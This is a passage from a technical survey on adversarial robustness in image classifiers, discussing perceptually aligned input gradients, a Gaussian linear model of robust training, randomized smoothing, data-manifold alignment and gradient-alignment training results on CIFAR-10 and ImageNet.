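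Reliance on high frequencies is clearest in standard convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Networks for MNIST and SVHN depend mainly on low frequencies, and those for ImageNet on low to middle frequencies, so reliance on high frequencies is not a general property of image classifiers.

These exceptions limit the Gaussian account. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation can change the label a linear classifier gives a point only if the perturbation's Mahalanobis length is at least the point's absolute score, measured in standard deviations of the score. A small shift along high-variance waves has a small Mahalanobis length, so it can't change the label of a typical Gaussian point. If a network fails under such a shift, the cause must be the network's nonlinearity or some non-Gaussian structure in the images.

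## Input gradients of adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, which is visible in plots of individual input gradients. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs and birds. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the object. Ilyas and colleagues tried to explain this observation with the Gaussian model. In that model, ℓ2 adversarial training turns the gradient toward the class-mean difference by suppressing low-variance directions. A larger perturbation budget turns the gradient further, and training with other norms turns it in other directions.

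### Drawing a gradient

An input gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel of one image, so it has the same shape as the image and can be drawn as one. For colour images, the only processing Tsipras and colleagues did was to clip values more than three standard deviations from the mean and rescale the rest to the range of pixel values. Rescaling removes the gradient's length, so the picture shows only its direction. The length also matters, since *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that it separates robust from vulnerable networks well.

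Following the gradient for many steps gives another kind of picture. Tsipras and colleagues let an attack move ImageNet photographs by an ℓ2 distance of up to 40, although the training budget was 1. The result often looked like an image of another class when the network was robust, and like a noisy copy of the original when it was standard. Researchers call the effect in robust networks, and the similar one seen in single gradients, perceptually aligned gradients. In a linear classifier, a single gradient and a many-step perturbation would both show the weight vector, but a network's gradient changes along the path.

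The result also depends on which output we differentiate. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) describes an earlier finding that the gradients of standard classifiers can change arbitrarily without affecting the loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the input to every class score changes each score's gradient but none of the predicted probabilities. The paper states that adversarial training prevents such changes, but adding a shared function also leaves the loss on attacked images unchanged. Using the gradient of the loss, or of the difference between two scores, avoids this problem.

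### What replaces the class-mean difference

Image classes have no single direction like μ. Averaging photographs of dogs gives a blur, and the change that would turn a dog into a cat depends on the photograph. Researchers have therefore compared input gradients with the image itself, with the direction from the image to examples of another class, and with directions along the data manifold, the curved surface near which real images are assumed to lie.

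Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide another stand-in. They estimate the score, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Subtracting the score for all images from the score for one class gives the gradient of that class's log-probability. In the two-class Gaussian model with added noise of variance σ², this gradient is parallel to (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ. The best rule under some ℓ2 attack has the same direction, with σ² in place of the constant c, so a diffusion model's noise level acts like a perturbation budget.

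### Alignment with the image itself

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, measured how closely a gradient g matches its image x by

α(x) = |x·g| / ‖g‖₂.

For a linear classifier with its boundary through the origin, α(x) equals the distance from x to the boundary, so alignment and robustness are the same quantity for any covariance. If we drop the absolute value and multiply by the label, the average over the data is ‖μ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and μ. In the two-coordinate example, this average is 0.40 for the standard classifier and 1.92 for the best rule at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

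Etmann and colleagues penalised the squared length of the loss gradient to get networks of varying robustness. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths, then attacked 1,000 images per network in three ways. The median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary on ImageNet, but on MNIST it rose and then levelled off.

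The relation was much weaker for individual images. On MNIST, images with higher alignment were also harder to attack, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation within any network. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinearity. A ReLU network's score is x·g plus a term from its biases (the constants added in each layer), and the linear identity holds only when the bias term is small. They also derived an upper bound on robustness that includes the alignment as one part. On ImageNet, alignment's share of the bound grew from less than 55% to almost 85% as the penalty increased, so the more robust networks behaved more like the linear model.

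On ImageNet, x·g was negative about as often as positive, so the median of α rose because x·g/‖g‖₂ spread more widely, not because images came to resemble their gradients more. The Gaussian model predicts this wider spread, because robust training turns the gradient toward directions in which the data vary more. In the two-coordinate example, the standard deviation of a class along the gradient rises from 0.14 to 0.92 between the same two rules. The ImageNet result supports this explanation only indirectly, since each image has its own gradient and nobody measured the variance along it.

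*DeepDefense* (2025) trains networks so that the gradient is parallel to the input at every layer. Perturbations perpendicular to the input then have no first-order effect on the loss. The argument omits perturbations parallel to the input on the grounds that they mostly rescale existing features.

### Robustness through random noise

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) tested whether aligned gradients are specific to adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. Their network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, and they estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies. Attacks of ℓ2 size 40 made photographs resemble the target class, as they do for adversarially trained networks.

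The linear model predicts this result. Adding noise of variance σ² to the training inputs changes the covariance from Σ to Σ + σ²I, so the most accurate rule on the noisy data is (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹μ. In the two-coordinate example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.55 gives almost the same rule as the best one for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and its gradient is 17° from μ instead of 79°. More noise should bring the gradient closer to μ. Kaur and colleagues compared standard deviations of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At 1, the attack tended to produce a single object of the target class, while at 0.25 it scattered parts of such objects over the image. They judged the images by eye and reported no measure of alignment.

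Some of the effect of noise must come from nonlinearity, because averaging a linear classifier over noisy inputs leaves its gradient unchanged, while averaging a standard network's gradients over noisy inputs makes images of them look sharper. The noise added in training and the averaging afterwards may therefore both contribute. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) analyses the training loss of any model under Gaussian noise and finds that it contains a term, dependent on the noise level, that aligns gradients.

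### Sensitivity on and off the data manifold

Small adversarial perturbations against ordinary networks mostly move inputs off the data manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that they often do so almost at right angles. It proposed that training drives the loss close to zero everywhere on the manifold, so the quickest way to raise the loss is to leave it. This explanation doesn't involve fragile class signal. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found that adversarial images made against adversarially trained networks lie closer to the manifold than those made against standard ones. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) estimated the fraction of the gradient that lies along the manifold. In one comparison, it was 0.68 after adversarial training and 0.31 after standard training, and ℓ2 adversarial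 training raised it on every task.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connect these measurements to robustness. They prove that for very small random noise, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold equals the network's sensitivity to off-manifold noise divided by its total sensitivity. The theorem is a fact of geometry and doesn't explain why robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity. To explain that, they point out that a penalty on the gradient's length splits into an on-manifold and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part makes it harder to fit the labels, but reducing the off-manifold part doesn't.

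One experiment trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient-length penalties, random noise and ℓ2 adversarial training, each at many strengths. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, provided 128 directions along the image manifold at each image, out of 3,072 in total. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. As the strength increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. At high strengths, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it.

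The best linear rules change in the same way, since the narrow coordinate's weight shrinks by a much larger factor than the wide one's as the ℓ2 budget grows. This experiment comes closest, of those on networks, to testing whether robust training suppresses low-variance directions, because an autoencoder keeps mainly the directions in which images vary most. It gives less support to the idea that low-variance directions are useful. If off-manifold directions had contained much label information of their own, accuracy should have dropped as soon as the networks stopped using them.

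Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment by comparing each network's gradient with a diffusion model's score, using a similarity measure that matches human judgements well. Similarity rose with the strength of robust training, peaked and then declined. They call the networks near the peak Bayes-aligned, meaning that their gradients resemble those of the most accurate classifier. In the Gaussian model, by contrast, the most accurate classifier has the poorly aligned gradient, and alignment with μ increases as the budget grows to ‖μ‖₂.

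Part of the disagreement may come from the reference used to judge the gradients. On CIFAR-10, that reference was the score of images with added noise of standard deviation 0.5. In the two-coordinate example, we can compare gradients with that of the most accurate rule for data with this much added noise. The standard classifier's gradient is 59° away, the ridge rule with c = 0.25 matches exactly, and the rule for a budget near ‖μ‖₂ is 20° away. So alignment with a reference at a fixed noise level can peak even while the gradient keeps turning toward μ. The analogy is loose, because Srinivas and colleagues used the score of the images and not the gradient of a classifier. The gradients of their most heavily regularised networks also no longer looked like images.

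In their theoretical argument, they divide each image into a signal, such as the animal, and a distractor, such as the background, which by itself is independent of the label. They claim that the most accurate classifier's gradient is zero on the distractor, but this requires the distractor to be independent of the signal within each class, which their definition doesn't guarantee. In the earlier example with μ = (1, 0) and a correlation of 0.8, the second coordinate is a distractor, yet Fisher's rule uses it to cancel noise.

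They also tested the idea on MNIST digits with a letter "A" placed at random above or below the digit. The letter and the digit are independent, so the objection doesn't apply here. A standard network was already more robust to noise on the letter than on the digit, and adversarial training greatly increased the difference.

### Training for aligned gradients

If robustness produces aligned gradients, the converse may also hold. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks on unperturbed images only, with an added penalty of one minus the cosine between the gradient of each class score and a target direction. Three of the targets point from the image to a representative of the class, which is either one arbitrary image, the class mean or the nearest image from a sample of the class. The fourth is the difference of diffusion scores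 described above. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under a strong standard set of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 or an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ2 attack | Under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: one image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class mean | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Target: nearest image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
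| Target: diffusion scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

The class-mean target is the nearest equivalent of setting w = μ, which makes the classifier in the two-coordinate example far more robust. But a single arbitrary image worked about as well as the class mean, so the exact direction seems to matter little for this network. Both targets may help because they are differences between natural images, which contain little energy in low-variance directions. The diffusion target did best, as the Gaussian model would suggest, since its counterpart in that model is an optimal robust rule.

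Results also depended on the architecture. Under the ℓ2 attack, a vision transformer reached 13.7% accuracy with the class-mean target, 61.0% with the diffusion target and 43.0% with ℓ2 adversarial training. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, both targets beat ℓ2 adversarial training by more than ten percentage points on both clean and attacked images. Ganz and colleagues also found that a heavier alignment penalty made networks more robust and their gradients more image-like, although they judged the gradients by eye.

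We can't attribute the robustness to direction alone, because the penalty may also have changed the gradient's length or the network's curvature. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* penalised only the length, on unperturbed images, and came close to the best known robustness on ImageNet. It also got significant robustness by forcing gradients to concentrate on image edges, with no other regularisation. Ganz and colleagues state that earlier length penalties did not produce aligned gradients, but such a penalty did make gradients more aligned in the networks of Etmann and colleagues and of Srinivas and colleagues. The linear model predicts this increase in alignment, since an ℓ2 penalty on the weights also gives the ridge rule.

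Ganz and colleagues tested the penalty in a small experiment on synthetic data that lay on a straight line in the plane. Standard training and training with the nearest-image target both gave perfect accuracy on clean points, but a simple attack reduced the standard network's accuracy to 0% and the other's only to 75.5%. The direction across the line has no class signal, so the standard network was vulnerable because of accidental weight on that direction, as in the tilted classifiers that Tanay and Griffin studied. The penalty can repair this weakness, but when a narrow direction does contain a reliable signal, aligning the gradient with μ can make a classifier less robust, as it did in the earlier case μ = (1, 1).

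### The attack norm

The least tested prediction of the linear model is that input gradients depend on the norm used in training. Tsipras and colleagues found class-like adversarial examples after both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training, whereas in the Gaussian model ℓ∞ training can turn the gradient away from μ. We can't tell from these images whether the norm matters, because a gradient concentrated on a few edges may still look like the object to a person. Etmann and colleagues listed the choice of norm as an open question, and Srinivas and colleagues used only ℓ2 attacks. The clearest support is still the sparser gradients that Lunk and colleagues measured after ℓ∞ training.

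Ganz and colleagues varied the norm of the attack but not the norm of the gradient penalty. Their networks did better under the ℓ2 attack, which they attribute to the Euclidean nature of the cosine. However, the two attacks aren't equally strong. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

### Recent models, and robustness without alignment

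Recent work mostly assumes the link and uses it. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on adversarially trained ImageNet networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's decision.

Aligned gradients also pose a privacy risk. In a model inversion attack, someone reconstructs a person's face from a recognition model by following its gradients. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) found that these attacks work better when the model's gradients lie closer to the manifold of an image generator. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) compared face-recognition models and found that more robust ones generally had more recognisable gradients. Eyes, nose and mouth were visible in the gradients of the adversarially trained models. The comparison is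 visual and uses gradients rescaled to a common size.

For vision-language models, the evidence comes from internal features instead of gradients. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) measured how well distances between a model's features match human judgements of image similarity. Robust training raised the largest CLIP model's score, averaged over six types of image change, from 65.6 to between 73 and 74.

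*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examined the whole region of inputs that a network assigns to a class, whereas the other studies looked at gradients near real images. It compared the directions in which this region extends most with the directions that explain 90% of the variance of natural images. The overlap was no greater than chance in standard models and only slightly greater in the most robust ones.

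This is consistent with the linear model. A linear classifier assigns half of the input space to each class, and each half extends without limit in every direction perpendicular to w, even if w is parallel to μ. Similarly, a robust network's input gradient can look like an object at every photograph even though most inputs in its class regions don't resemble any object.
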